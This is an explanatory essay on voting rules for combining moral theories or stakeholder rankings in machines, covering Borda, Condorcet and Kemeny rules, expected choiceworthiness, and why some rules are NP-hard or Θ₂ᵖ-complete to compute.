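# Computational hardness of aggregating moral theories and stakeholder judgments

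## What does it mean for a vote to be hard to count?

A voting rule takes several rankings of the same options and returns a winner or a single collective ranking. Voting rules are most familiar from elections, but philosophers and computer scientists have also proposed them for machines. A machine could handle uncertainty about which moral theory is right by ranking the available actions under each theory and then combining the rankings. A machine that serves people who disagree could combine their rankings in the same way. The choice of rule affects both the outcome and the amount of computation. Most rules only require a computer to add up some numbers. For a few of the best-known rules, nobody has a method that stays fast on every input as the numbers of options and voters grow, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

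Research on these questions is called computational social choice. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) traces the interest in hard voting problems to work that John Bartholdi and colleagues published in 1989. The rules with hard-to-find winners include those of John Kemeny and of Charles Dodgson, the mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll. "Hard" has a technical meaning here, and defining it requires terms from voting theory and the theory of computation.

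### Twenty voters, three options

An option is one of the things voted on: an action, a plan, a response that a language model might give. (Voting theorists say "candidate" or "alternative".) A voter is whatever supplies a ranking, so a moral theory or a written principle can be a voter as well as a person can. The profile is the collection of all the voters' rankings. Here is a small one, with 20 voters and the options a, b and c:

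- 8 voters rank a first, b second and c third.
- 7 voters rank b first, c second and a third.
- 5 voters rank c first, a second and b third.

The same profile can describe one agent who is unsure which of three moral theories is right. Each theory's voting weight is the agent's credence in it, meaning the probability the agent gives to that theory. Credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 match the shares 8, 7 and 5 out of 20, so every calculation below gives the same result under either interpretation.

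We now compare the options two at a time. Thirteen voters (the groups of eight and five) prefer a to b, and seven prefer b to a. The majority margin of a over b is the weight for a minus the weight for b, which is 6, or 0.30 in credences. Option b beats c by 15 to 5, a margin of 10, and c beats a by 12 to 8, a margin of 4.

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in these pairwise votes. This profile has none because it contains a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Each voter's ranking is consistent, and the inconsistency appears only when the rankings are combined, as the Marquis de Condorcet observed in 1785. Elkind and colleagues regard such cycles as the main source of paradoxes in voting, though they cite several empirical studies suggesting that cycles are rare in real elections. Those studies concern human electorates, and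 it is much less clear how often the rankings of three or four moral theories would form a cycle.

One solution is to ignore the pairwise votes and give each option points. Under the Borda rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, and the option with the highest weighted total wins. Option a gets two points from each of the eight voters and one from each of the five, for a total of 21. Option b gets 8 + 14 = 22, and c gets 7 + 10 = 17. So b wins, although 13 of the 20 voters prefer a to b.

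Those 13 voters may well complain, but a majority could complain whatever the result, since 12 voters prefer c to a and 15 prefer b to c. A rule that gives weight to majorities therefore needs a way to choose which one to override, and a natural approach is to depart from the votes as little as possible. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking with the fewest weighted pairwise disagreements with the voters. Dodgson's rule picks the option that needs the fewest swaps of adjacent options in the voters' rankings to become the Condorcet winner, and Young's picks the option that needs the fewest voters removed to become the Condorcet winner. Reading the ballots is quick under all of these rules, but searching for the smallest change is slow because there are so many possible changes.

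### How running time grows

Complexity theorists measure running time in elementary steps, as a function of input size, rather than in seconds, which depend on the machine. Stenseke (2024) points out in *On the computational complexity of ethics* that a 1960s computer and a modern one have to go through the same steps when they run the same algorithm, even if the modern one is a million times faster.

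For a vote, the input is a profile with m options and n voters. To find every majority margin, a program goes through the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of options and checks which option in each pair each voter ranks higher. This takes 60 look-ups with 3 options and 20 voters, and 435,000 with 30 options and 1,000 voters. This growth is polynomial, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input size. Doubling the input size s multiplies the number of steps by eight if an algorithm takes s³ steps, but squares it if growth is exponential, as with 2ˢ steps.

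Stenseke's illustration is a salad bar where the taste of a mixture cannot be predicted from its ingredients, so that finding the best salad means trying every combination. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 salads, and at one salad a second the tasting takes about 34 years. At a billion salads a second, 50 ingredients take 13 days and 60 take some 37 years. (Stenseke's text has 37 billion years for that last figure, which is a slip.)

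Rankings multiply faster still, since m options allow m! of them, that is, m × (m − 1) × … × 1.

| Options | Pairs to compare | Subsets | Rankings | Time to try every ranking at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 billionths of a second |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 | 4 thousandths of a second |
| 15 | 105 | 32,768 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 22 minutes |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 77 years |
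| 30 | 435 | 1,073,741,824 | 2.7 × 10³² | 8 million billion years |

Faster hardware helps little at the bottom of the table. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle 22 options in about the time the slower one needs for 20.

However, a problem is not hard just because it has a huge number of possible answers. There are 30! ways to arrange 30 numbers, but any laptop can sort them almost instantly because it doesn't have to search through the arrangements. The Borda rule also selects one of m! possible rankings, and a program can find it by adding up each option's points and sorting the totals. To call a rule hard, we need a reason to think no such shortcut exists, which the theory of complexity classes provides.

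### P, NP and the classes above them

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. The question "Does b win under the Borda rule?" is in P. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not anyone can find the proof quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, explain the difference with a Sudoku puzzle, which may take a long time to solve but only seconds to check.

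The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives a larger example in his blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The problem is to determine whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, a group that computer scientists call a clique. Given a list of 300 names, a program needs to check only 44,850 pairs. But Fortnow writes that nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

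The class coNP is the counterpart of NP in which every "no" answer, rather than every "yes", has a proof that is quick to check. For example, coNP contains the question "Is it true that no 300 users of this network are all friends?" Listing 300 users who are all friends proves that the answer is "no", but nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that a large network has no such group.

Reductions link these problems. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for Y also gives a fast algorithm for X. To show that a voting rule is hard to compute, a researcher must reduce a problem already known to be hard to the voting rule, not the reverse. For example, the researcher might show how to turn any network into a profile whose voting outcome reveals whether the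 network contains a clique of a given size. Any fast algorithm for the voting rule could then be used to find cliques quickly.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The clique problem is NP-complete, and so is 3-SAT, the standard starting point, which asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these three holds". Fortnow counts tens of thousands of NP-complete problems. They all reduce to each other, so a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all of them. If such an algorithm exists, then P = NP.

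Two larger classes matter for voting. The first, Θ₂ᵖ, contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it can send one batch of parallel questions to a device that instantly answers any NP question. One example is whether the largest clique in network A is at least as large as the largest in network B. A "yes" has no obvious short proof, since it depends on what B lacks as well as on what A contains. But the computer can ask the device, in one batch, whether each network has a clique of size 1, of size 2, and so on, and then compare the two maximum sizes. Θ₂ᵖ contains both NP and coNP, and its hardest problems are called Θ₂ᵖ-complete. The second class, PSPACE, is wider still. It contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs.

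### Finding a winner, finding a ranking, checking an answer

A rule can be hard for one task and easy for another. Elkind and colleagues call winner determination, which means computing a rule's output from the voters' preferences, the most important computational task in voting. But the output may be a single option or a whole ranking, and the single option can be easier to find. If we add a fourth option d to the example and all 20 voters put it first, d is the Condorcet winner. Kemeny's, Dodgson's and Young's rules all choose the Condorcet winner when there is one, so we can find the winner from the pairwise counts in polynomial time. Producing the full ranking still requires resolving the cycle among a, b and c, which is trivial with three options but may not be with thirty options below the winner and many overlapping cycles.

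Checking a proposed answer is a separate task from finding one. With the Borda rule, anyone who doubts the result can redo the sum. With a rule that looks for the ranking with the fewest disagreements, the difficulty depends on which claim is being checked. Checking that a given ranking has at most 500 disagreements only requires counting them. Checking that no other ranking has fewer is a coNP problem, and a short proof may not exist. Checking that option x wins means checking that the best ranking with x on top has no more disagreements than the best ranking with any rival on top. If a rule's winner problem is Θ₂ᵖ-complete, there is no general way to provide a short, checkable proof that an option won, unless NP = coNP. That could matter to people who are affected by a machine's decision and want to verify it.

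### Worst cases and real ones

If a rule is NP-hard, then no algorithm computes it correctly on every profile in polynomial time, unless P = NP. This result is about how running time grows with the size of the input, so it doesn't matter for a vote over three options, where a program can try all six rankings. It is also about the worst inputs of each size, and the profiles that researchers construct in hardness proofs may not resemble any that real voters or moral theories would produce. An algorithm can be exact and fast on nearly all the profiles it is given, or fast on every profile but slightly wrong, without contradicting any hardness theorem.

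However, an algorithm that has been fast on typical inputs may still be slow on the next one. Stenseke gives the example of a self-driving ambulance, which needs to make ethical decisions quickly. Its designers would want a bound on the longest possible delay as well as a short average delay. The worst case also matters if somebody can choose the profile to stall the system.

"NP-hard" also does not mean "takes 2ⁿ steps". Until October 2026, many researchers worked with a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it that month. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the exponent in OpenAI's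 version grows in proportion to n·log log n/√(log n). That running time is still far above any polynomial. Fortnow adds that the algorithm brings nothing new for some other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. Lower bounds for voting problems that rest on the hypothesis have lost their support, though they may still be true. NP-hardness results are unaffected because they never relied on the hypothesis.

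The episode also shows that an algorithm's growth rate can be a poor guide to its usefulness in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that attains the main theorem's bound is just an exhaustive search until the input reaches 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow judges that the new algorithm will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique used in practical SAT solvers. Those solvers take exponential time in the worst case but do well on many real problems.

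### P versus NP in December 2026

Every hardness result for a voting rule depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved or disproved. Fortnow's post of 3 December 2026 calls the P versus NP question the biggest open problem in mathematics, now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof.

Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that his confidence in this fell from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then rose to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP. This theorem is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. It states that no polynomial-size, formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, which is a sum of products computed from a square table of numbers. Since the late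 1970s, researchers had treated it as a warm-up for P versus NP.

Researchers disagree about how close the P versus NP question is to being settled. Basu and Sabin quote Aaronson as feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in a lifetime, from people or machines, and thinks the field has no good approach to the problem.

A proof that P ≠ NP would change little in voting theory's hardness results, except that they would no longer depend on that assumption. A proof that P = NP would put the winner problems for the Kemeny, Dodgson and Young rules in P, because Θ₂ᵖ would then equal P. The algorithms might still be too slow to use, a possibility Fortnow also raises.

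## Why would a machine let moral theories vote, and by which rule?

The Kemeny, Dodgson and Young rules are hard to compute, but this matters for a machine only if its designers have a reason to use one. Philosophers have proposed several ways to combine moral theories. Many favour a weighted average where possible, and use voting when the theories do not provide the numbers an average needs.

### Averaging over moral theories

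An agent is morally uncertain if it could know every relevant fact about its options and still not know which one is right. *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014) describes a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and three patients, a man called Greg and two chimpanzees. She can give the whole vial to Greg (option a), split it among the three (option b) or give it all to the chimpanzees (option c). If she splits it, Greg recovers almost completely and the chimpanzees recover halfway. Susan has credence 0.5 in the view that chimpanzees' welfare has no moral value and 0.5 in the view that it counts as much as human welfare.

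The choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given theory. Expected choiceworthiness is the average of these values, weighted by credence:

EC(x) = C(T₁) × CW₁(x) + C(T₂) × CW₂(x) + …

Here C(T₁) is the agent's credence in the first theory and CW₁(x) is the choiceworthiness of option x according to that theory.

| Option | No value for chimpanzees (0.5) | Equal value (0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
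|---|---|---|---|
| a: all to Greg | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| b: split | 99 | 199 | 149 |
| c: all to the chimpanzees | 0 | 200 | 100 |

Option b wins, although it ranks first under neither view. (The table in MacAskill's thesis lists 0 for option a under the second view, which is a slip, since the thesis values Greg's full cure at 100 under both.) *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends maximizing expected choiceworthiness as the default, arguing that agents should treat moral uncertainty as they treat uncertainty about facts.

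### When theories only rank

The formula requires that each theory define how much better one option is than another, and that the theories share a common scale.

Some theories meet neither. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Kant's ethics only ranks acts. On their reading, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. Any numbers in the right order then represent the theory equally well. Suppose the second view in Susan's case only ranked c above b and b above a. The numbers 0, 1 and 200 for a, b and c would then serve as well as 100, 199 and 200. With the new numbers, b's expected choiceworthiness falls from 149 to 50, and c wins with 100.

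Two theories may lack a common scale even if the gaps between each theory's values are meaningful. Susan's two views share a scale because both value Greg's full cure at 100. But if an agent could kill one person to save fifty, a rights-based theory would forbid it and utilitarianism would require it, and nothing in either theory determines which one has the higher stakes. Multiplying all of one theory's numbers by a positive constant changes nothing in that theory, but it can change which option has the highest average. If we divided the second column of Susan's table by 1,000, option a would win with an average of 50.05, against 49.6 for b.

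If we set the exchange rate between two theories using a case that both value, the rate can depend on which case we pick. MacAskill and colleagues show this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, a view that gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. In their example, the utilitarian value of a life is its length in years and the prioritarian value is the square root of that length. Giving nine more years to someone who has lived 16 is worth 9 on the first theory and √25 − √16 = 1 on the second, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. For someone who has lived 64 years, the same nine years are worth 9 and √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units. (The book rounds 0.54 to 0.5 and gets 18.)

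Several philosophers thought these difficulties ended the project. According to MacAskill and colleagues, John Broome called the problem "devastating" and Derek Parfit called it "fatal".

### The credence-weighted Borda rule

MacAskill answers that voting theory already deals with combining rankings from voters whose strengths of preference nobody can compare. If moral theories replace the voters, each weighted by its credence, every voting rule becomes a rule for acting under moral uncertainty.

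The two simplest rules of this type use only each theory's top choice. My Favourite Theory follows the theory with the highest credence, and My Favourite Option picks the option most likely to be the best. MacAskill and colleagues reject both because of this case. A judge, Julia, is confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill people if she acquits. She can convict (a), order a retrial (b) or acquit (c). Julia has a credence of 0.35 in a utilitarian theory that ranks the options a, b, c; 0.34 in a version of common-sense morality that ranks them b, c, a; and 0.31 in a duty-based theory that ranks them c, b, a. Both rules select conviction, even though Julia is certain that a retrial is at least the second-best option.

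Under the Borda rule, b scores 0.35 + 2 × 0.34 + 0.31 = 1.34, c scores 0.96 and a scores 0.70, so Julia orders the retrial. Option b is also the Condorcet winner, since it beats a by 0.65 to 0.35 and c by 0.69 to 0.31. The case is therefore evidence against the simple rules, but it does not help in choosing between Borda and the Condorcet rules, which select the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

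A second case involves a cycle. A manager who must choose among three job applicants has a credence of 0.30 in a view that ranks them a, b, c; 0.30 in one that ranks them b, c, a; and 0.40 in one that ranks them c, a, b. The Borda rule chooses c, which scores 1.10 against 1.00 for a and 0.90 for b. The Simpson–Kramer method, a Condorcet rule that picks the option whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest, also chooses c, because c loses to b by only 0.20, while a and b each lose once by 0.40. The philosophers invented the case, so it shows that moral views can form a cycle but not how often they do.

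The Borda rule is a fallback for theories that only rank options. Suppose two equally credible theories have no common scale. The first assigns options a, b and c the values 10, 9 and 0, and the second assigns them 0, 90 and 100. All three options tie under Borda, although b is close to the top on both theories. For such cases, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance voting, which rescales the theories until their values have equal variance and then averages them. Here that means dividing the second theory's values by ten, after which b wins with an average of 9, against 5 for a and 5 for c.

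### Updating consistency

MacAskill and colleagues write that Condorcet rules are the "gold standard" in voting theory, but they reject all of them for moral uncertainty because the rules violate a condition they call updating consistency. Suppose an agent's rule ranks x above y, and the agent then becomes more confident in a theory that also ranks x above y, scaling down its other credences in proportion. The condition requires the rule to keep x above y.

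In their counterexample, Jane, a military commander, must take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction (a), bomb an ammunition factory (b), go in moderately armed (c) or go in heavily armed (d). She divides her credence among five theories, and then hears new arguments for the fifth.

| Theory | Ranking | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | a, b, c, d | 5/16 | 5/20 |
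| Partialist consequentialism | d, a, b, c | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| Mild non-consequentialism | d, a, c, b | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | b, c, d, a | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | c, d, b, a | 1/16 | 5/20 |

Before the update, the Simpson–Kramer method chooses d because it has the smallest worst defeat. Option d loses to c by 4/16, while a and b each have a defeat of 6/16 and c has one of 8/16. After the update, d loses to c by 8/20 and b's worst defeat is 2/20, so the method chooses b. The fifth theory ranks d above b, so Jane's choice became worse according to that theory after she became more confident in it.

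Other Condorcet rules share the Simpson–Kramer method's problem. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more options, every Condorcet rule fails the matching condition for elections, which is that an extra voter's ballot should never make the result worse for that voter. With three options, some Condorcet rules, including Simpson–Kramer, satisfy the condition, so the objection has less force for a machine that chooses among very few actions.

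The Borda rule passes the test for a simple reason. If the update moves a share t of the remaining credence to theory T, the new gap between the scores of x and y is (1 − t) times the old gap plus t times the gap in the points that T assigns. If both gaps favour x, so does the result. In Jane's case the Borda winner changes from a to d, which the fifth theory ranks higher. (The book's own sum gives the fifth theory a weight of 4 rather than 5 after the update, which swaps second and third place but leaves d the winner.)

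Other rules that assign fixed points to positions also pass. To single out Borda, MacAskill and colleagues add a condition called cancellation, which requires all the options to tie if the agent's credence is evenly split on every pair of them. Peyton Young proved that Borda is the only points-based rule that satisfies it.

### Tarsney's reply

The philosopher Christian Tarsney accepts the analogy with voting but makes two objections to the Borda rule. The first is that Borda's points add numerical information that is missing from theories that only rank options. Giving one point per place treats the gap between first and second as equal to the gap between second and third, and a ranking alone doesn't support this.

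The second objection is that the result depends on how the agent divides up the options. In the 20-voter example with the cycle, b won the Borda count with 22 points to 21 for a and 17 for c. Suppose we add a′, a slightly worse version of a, such as the same action performed ten minutes late, and every voter ranks it just below a. Now a scores 41, b and c score 29 each, and a′ scores 21, so a wins because of an option that nobody would choose. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, makes the same complaint about elections, calling the Borda rule implausibly sensitive to near-copies and to options that every voter finds inferior. MacAskill's remedy is to put a measure on the set of options, so that splitting one option into several does not increase its influence. Tarsney doubts that any natural measure can avoid making the result depend on irrelevant facts about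 the situation.

Tarsney instead proposes a Condorcet rule, the McKelvey uncovered set. Option x covers option y if x beats y, x beats everything that y beats, and everything that beats x also beats y. The rule permits any option that no other option covers. It uses only the direction of each pairwise majority, so it needs no assumption about gaps. A Condorcet winner covers every other option, so if there is one, it is the only option the rule permits.

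According to Tarsney, this rule mostly escapes the objection from updating consistency, and Jane's case fits that claim. Before the update, the uncovered options are a, b and d, since b covers c. Afterwards they are a, c and d, since a covers b. The update replaces b with c, the fifth theory's first choice. But the rule often fails to single out one option. In the hiring case it permits all three applicants, although MacAskill and colleagues find it obvious that c should get the job.

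Real agents rarely face theories that all have the same form. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney points out that some theories only sort options into permissible and impermissible, some rank them, some assign numbers and some allow infinite values. A rule that suits one kind may ignore information from another, or may not apply to it at all. One could strip every theory down to the simplest form, or add structure to the simpler ones. Tarsney tentatively prefers a third option, combining theories in several stages, as the least bad. A machine using this approach might hold a vote at one stage and take an average at another.

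### A parliament of theories

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) adds bargaining before the vote. The agent imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote by proportional chances voting, in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. Even a large majority then has a motive to bargain with small minorities, because any option that gets votes might win. To avoid the risk of picking an option with almost no support, Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain as if a lottery will follow, but then have the agent choose the option with the most votes. Real delegates would soon notice this deception, so the method depends on the delegates being imaginary.

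In their example, a diner named Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of 100 delegates, 40 count only human welfare and favour the pie, which Kira would enjoy most. Another 30 count vertebrates but not clams and favour the linguine, and 10 count all animals and favour the curry. The last 20 forbid pork but permit either of the other dishes. My Favourite Theory recommends the pie, and My Favourite Option recommends the linguine. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it. This is their judgment of how the bargaining would go, because they do not specify a procedure that a program could run.

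The parliament can also produce a Condorcet cycle when it compares options one pair at a time, and a series of separate decisions can be worse than another available series. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* finds that the Borda rule and other methods that avoid comparing value across theories can likewise recommend sequences of choices that every theory rates as worse than the opposite choices. The parliament could avoid this by deciding everything at once, but Newberry and Ord concede that this would be an "intractably complex decision".

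### From philosophy to machines

Kyle Bogosian argued in 2017 that because moral philosophers disagree, engineers should design machines to be uncertain about morality. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) describe his framework in *Computer Says I Don't Know* as treating moral uncertainty as a vote among theories. The machine weights each action's choiceworthiness under each theory by its credence in that theory, then ranks the actions by the result. Researchers have since trained reinforcement-learning agents that vote across theories.

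Credences from general surveys may not suit the situation a machine faces, so Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, adjust them separately for each action. In their example, a small firefighting robot called FROBO is in a burning hospital during a blockade and can save either scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right. FROBO starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a duty-based theory. Utilitarianism favours the insulin, but only because of a forecast about the blockade that FROBO's limited processor cannot make reliably. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the utilitarian credence for the left room by a reliability factor of 0.1 and rescale the total to 1, giving 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for the duty-based theory. The credences for the right room stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

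This method can override a unanimous verdict. In a second version of the case, utilitarianism values the left room at 1 and the right at 0, and a mixed theory of rules and consequences values them at 4 and 3. Both theories favour the left room. But the mixed theory has a reliable rule about saving patients, so the credence given to it when scoring the right room rises from 0.4 to 0.87, and the right room wins by 2.61 to 2.2. Szabo and Modgil do not consider this a defect. They regard it as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the total. A designer who disagrees could apply one adjusted set of credences to all the actions in a decision. This would prevent the reversal, because every term in the left room's sum would be larger.

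### Combining theories and combining people

A machine may aggregate people's judgments as well as moral theories, and the two tasks are easy to confuse because the arithmetic is the same. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, separate them. Moral aggregation combines the considerations that bear on an option, such as harms, duties and rights, while social aggregation combines different people's judgments. They handle uncertainty about which theory is correct in a further step, using expected choiceworthiness, extended to cover uncertainty about the facts.

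They illustrate this with a content-moderation system that must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. The picture shows a naked child, but it is also a historical document in the public domain. If the system counts the considerations in favour of each option, leaving the photograph up wins by two to one. If it compares only the consideration it treats as most decisive for each option, the two can tie. Baum and Slavkovik argue that developers cannot avoid this choice by asking the public, because social aggregation "merely relocates" moral aggregation. Someone still has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and which rule combines them, and these are moral decisions too. They add that some questions should not go to a vote. For example, a person who objects to nudity may reasonably want their own phone to block it, whatever other users think.

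This argument shows that a vote among stakeholders needs a moral justification, but it gives no reason to prefer one voting rule over another. But the distinction affects the case for Condorcet rules.

### Who needs a Condorcet rule?

Tarsney gives the best reasons for using a Condorcet rule to aggregate moral theories. Pairwise majorities use only the information that a ranking contains, and adding options that a Condorcet winner beats cannot unseat it, whereas adding one inferior copy of an option can change the Borda result. However, Condorcet rules fail updating consistency, and they conflict with the intuition that margins of victory should count. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this intuition with a tennis tournament in which one player wins every match on a final tiebreak, while another loses narrowly to that player but easily beats everyone else. They admit that it is not obvious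 which player should win the tournament.

Two further reasons favor a Condorcet rule when the voters are people. First, Condorcet rules offer few opportunities to gain by misreporting one's preferences. MacAskill and colleagues set this advantage aside for theories because the agent already knows how each theory ranks the options, but a stakeholder can lie. Second, a majority of people may have a legitimate complaint if a machine overrides them, whereas outvoting a moral theory does not wrong it. The case for a Condorcet rule is stronger for stakeholders than for theories, although Moulin's theorem still counts against it, since a stakeholder could sometimes do better by not taking part.

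Some Condorcet rules, such as the Simpson–Kramer method and the uncovered set, are quick to compute, so a good reason to want a Condorcet rule is not yet a reason to want one that is hard to compute. The argument from inferior copies does not support Kemeny's rule. In the 20-voter example, Kemeny's rule chooses a, which overrides the margin of 4 for c over a. If we add two inferior copies of a, that choice overrides the same margin three times, for a total of 12. Putting c first overrides only the margin of 10 for b over c, so c wins. Someone who wants Kemeny's rule needs a different argument, such as the axioms that single it out or the need for a complete ranking close to the votes.

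Writers in this debate hardly discuss how much computation it takes to combine the theories' verdicts. MacAskill and colleagues come closest in their chapter on theories that only rank options, where a footnote calls two other Condorcet rules "considerably more complex" than Simpson–Kramer. Newberry and Ord treat complexity as a burden on the person who is deliberating. Szabo and Modgil use computing limits to discount a theory's verdicts, and Baum and Slavkovik would like a moral theory that a machine can compute or approximate, but neither pair considers the computation needed to combine the verdicts. The table is for a machine that already has a list of options and each theory's assessment of them.

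| Rule | What the program does | Polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, including Bogosian's version | One weighted sum per option | Yes |
| Szabo and Modgil's adjusted credences | Rescales the credences for each option, then sums | Yes |
| Variance voting | Rescales each theory's values, then sums | Yes |
| My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option | Finds the largest credence or total of credences | Yes |
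| Credence-weighted Borda | Adds up points | Yes |
| Simpson–Kramer | Finds each option's worst pairwise defeat | Yes |
| McKelvey uncovered set | Checks every pair of options against every third option | Yes |
| Moral parliament | Simulates bargaining, then counts votes | Yes for the count; the bargaining has no specified algorithm |
| Kemeny, Dodgson, Young (not proposed by these philosophers) | Searches for the smallest change to the votes | No, unless P = NP |

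## Why is Kemeny's rule hard, and do three theories suffice?

Kemeny's rule, which John Kemeny published in 1959, chooses the ranking closest to the voters' rankings. It measures closeness by Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs of options that two rankings order differently. For example, the distance between the rankings a, b, c and b, c, a is 2, because they disagree about whether a ranks above b and whether a ranks above c, but both put b above c.

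The cost of a ranking r is its total distance from the voters' rankings, with each distance multiplied by the voter's weight. For moral theories, the weights are credences:

K(r) = C(T₁) × d(r, r₁) + C(T₂) × d(r, r₂) + …

Here r₁ is the first theory's ranking and d(r, r₁) is its Kendall tau distance from r. The rule picks the ranking with the lowest cost, and a machine that needs a single action takes the option at the top. In the 20-voter example, with credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the six possible rankings have these costs:

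| Ranking | Distance to a, b, c (0.40) | Distance to b, c, a (0.35) | Distance to c, a, b (0.25) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.20 |
| b, c, a | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.30 |
| c, a, b | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.50 |
| b, a, c | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.50 |
| a, c, b | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.70 |
| c, b, a | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.80 |

The rule returns a, b, c, so a wins. The Borda rule chose b from the same profile.

### Two arguments for the rule

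The first argument is axiomatic. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, proved that Kemeny's rule is the only rule for choosing rankings that meets three conditions. Neutrality requires the rule to treat all options alike. The Condorcet condition essentially requires that no option stand directly above another that a majority prefers to it. Consistency requires that if the rule chooses at least one of the same rankings for two separate groups of voters, it must choose exactly those shared rankings for the combined group.

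Because Kemeny's rule is consistent, it satisfies a limited version of updating consistency, the condition that led MacAskill and colleagues to reject Condorcet rules. Suppose the rule selects a ranking r, and the agent then becomes more confident in a theory whose own ranking is r. The rule still selects r, because r is at distance zero from that theory. Moulin's theorem applies to the remaining cases, in which the theory agrees with r about some pairs but not others. In *Kemeny Consensus Complexity*, Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021) similarly observe that strategic voters who want the rule to return a particular ranking can do no better than to submit that ranking.

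The second argument goes back to Condorcet and treats votes as evidence about a correct ranking. Suppose each voter judges each pair of options correctly with probability p > 1/2, and starts again if the judgments form a cycle. Each disagreement between a voter and the correct ranking then multiplies the probability of the profile by (1 − p)/p. Kemeny's ranking therefore makes the votes most probable, because it has the fewest disagreements. In the 20-voter profile, the ranking a, b, c has 24 disagreements and b, c, a has 26. If p is 0.6, the first ranking makes the votes (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 times as probable as the second.

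This argument supports Kemeny's ranking better than it supports Kemeny's winner. Suppose p is 0.51 and all six rankings were equally likely before the vote. The most probable ranking is still a, b, c, but the option most likely to be best is b, at 35.7% against 34.9% for a. Option b leads because both rankings that put it first (b, a, c and b, c, a) are fairly probable, while a, c, b is less so.

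The evidence model also fits people better than it fits moral theories. Doctors who rank treatments may all be estimating the same fact, with independent errors. But a credence of 0.40 in a moral theory is a 40% chance that the theory's ranking is exactly right, which is different from treating the ranking as an estimate with occasional errors. The axioms are therefore the stronger argument for using Kemeny's rule in a machine that aggregates moral theories.

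### Kemeny's rule as a problem about cycles

To see why the rule is hard to compute, it helps to rewrite the cost. Whichever way a ranking orders two options, it disagrees with somebody unless the voters are unanimous. If it follows the majority, the pair adds the minority's weight to the cost. If it overrides the majority, the pair adds the majority's weight, which is larger by exactly the majority margin. So

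K(r) = (the minority's weight, summed over all pairs) + (the margins that r overrides).

The first sum is the same for every ranking, and in the example it is 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.40 = 1.00. The ranking a, b, c overrides only the majority for c over a, which has a margin of 0.20, for a total of 1.20. The ranking b, c, a overrides the majority for a over b, which has a margin of 0.30.

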